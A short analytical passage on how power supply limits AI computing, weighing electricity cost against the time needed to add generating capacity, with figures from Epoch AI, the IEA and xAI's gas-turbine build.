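Companies can partly overcome limits on power by spending more money. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, argues that companies able to afford chips can probably afford power too, since it costs so much less. In Epoch AI's model, electricity would be only 13% of the total cost even if its price doubled, and using 61% more of it at that price would add 8% to the cost of computing. Ostrovsky also cites xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. But the IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than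 the data centre's demand, and doubts that this route is necessarily faster for large sites while turbines are scarce.

The shortage therefore comes more from the time it takes to add power than from its price. A slowdown in transistors would leave developers more time to respond than most surprises, because the shortfall would build up by 5 to 10% a year and TSMC announces each node's power saving years before production. A developer could foresee most of the shortfall and order more generating capacity, so the loss of compute should usually be nearer 4% than 38%. A developer whose grid connection can't grow at any price would lose the full 38%.
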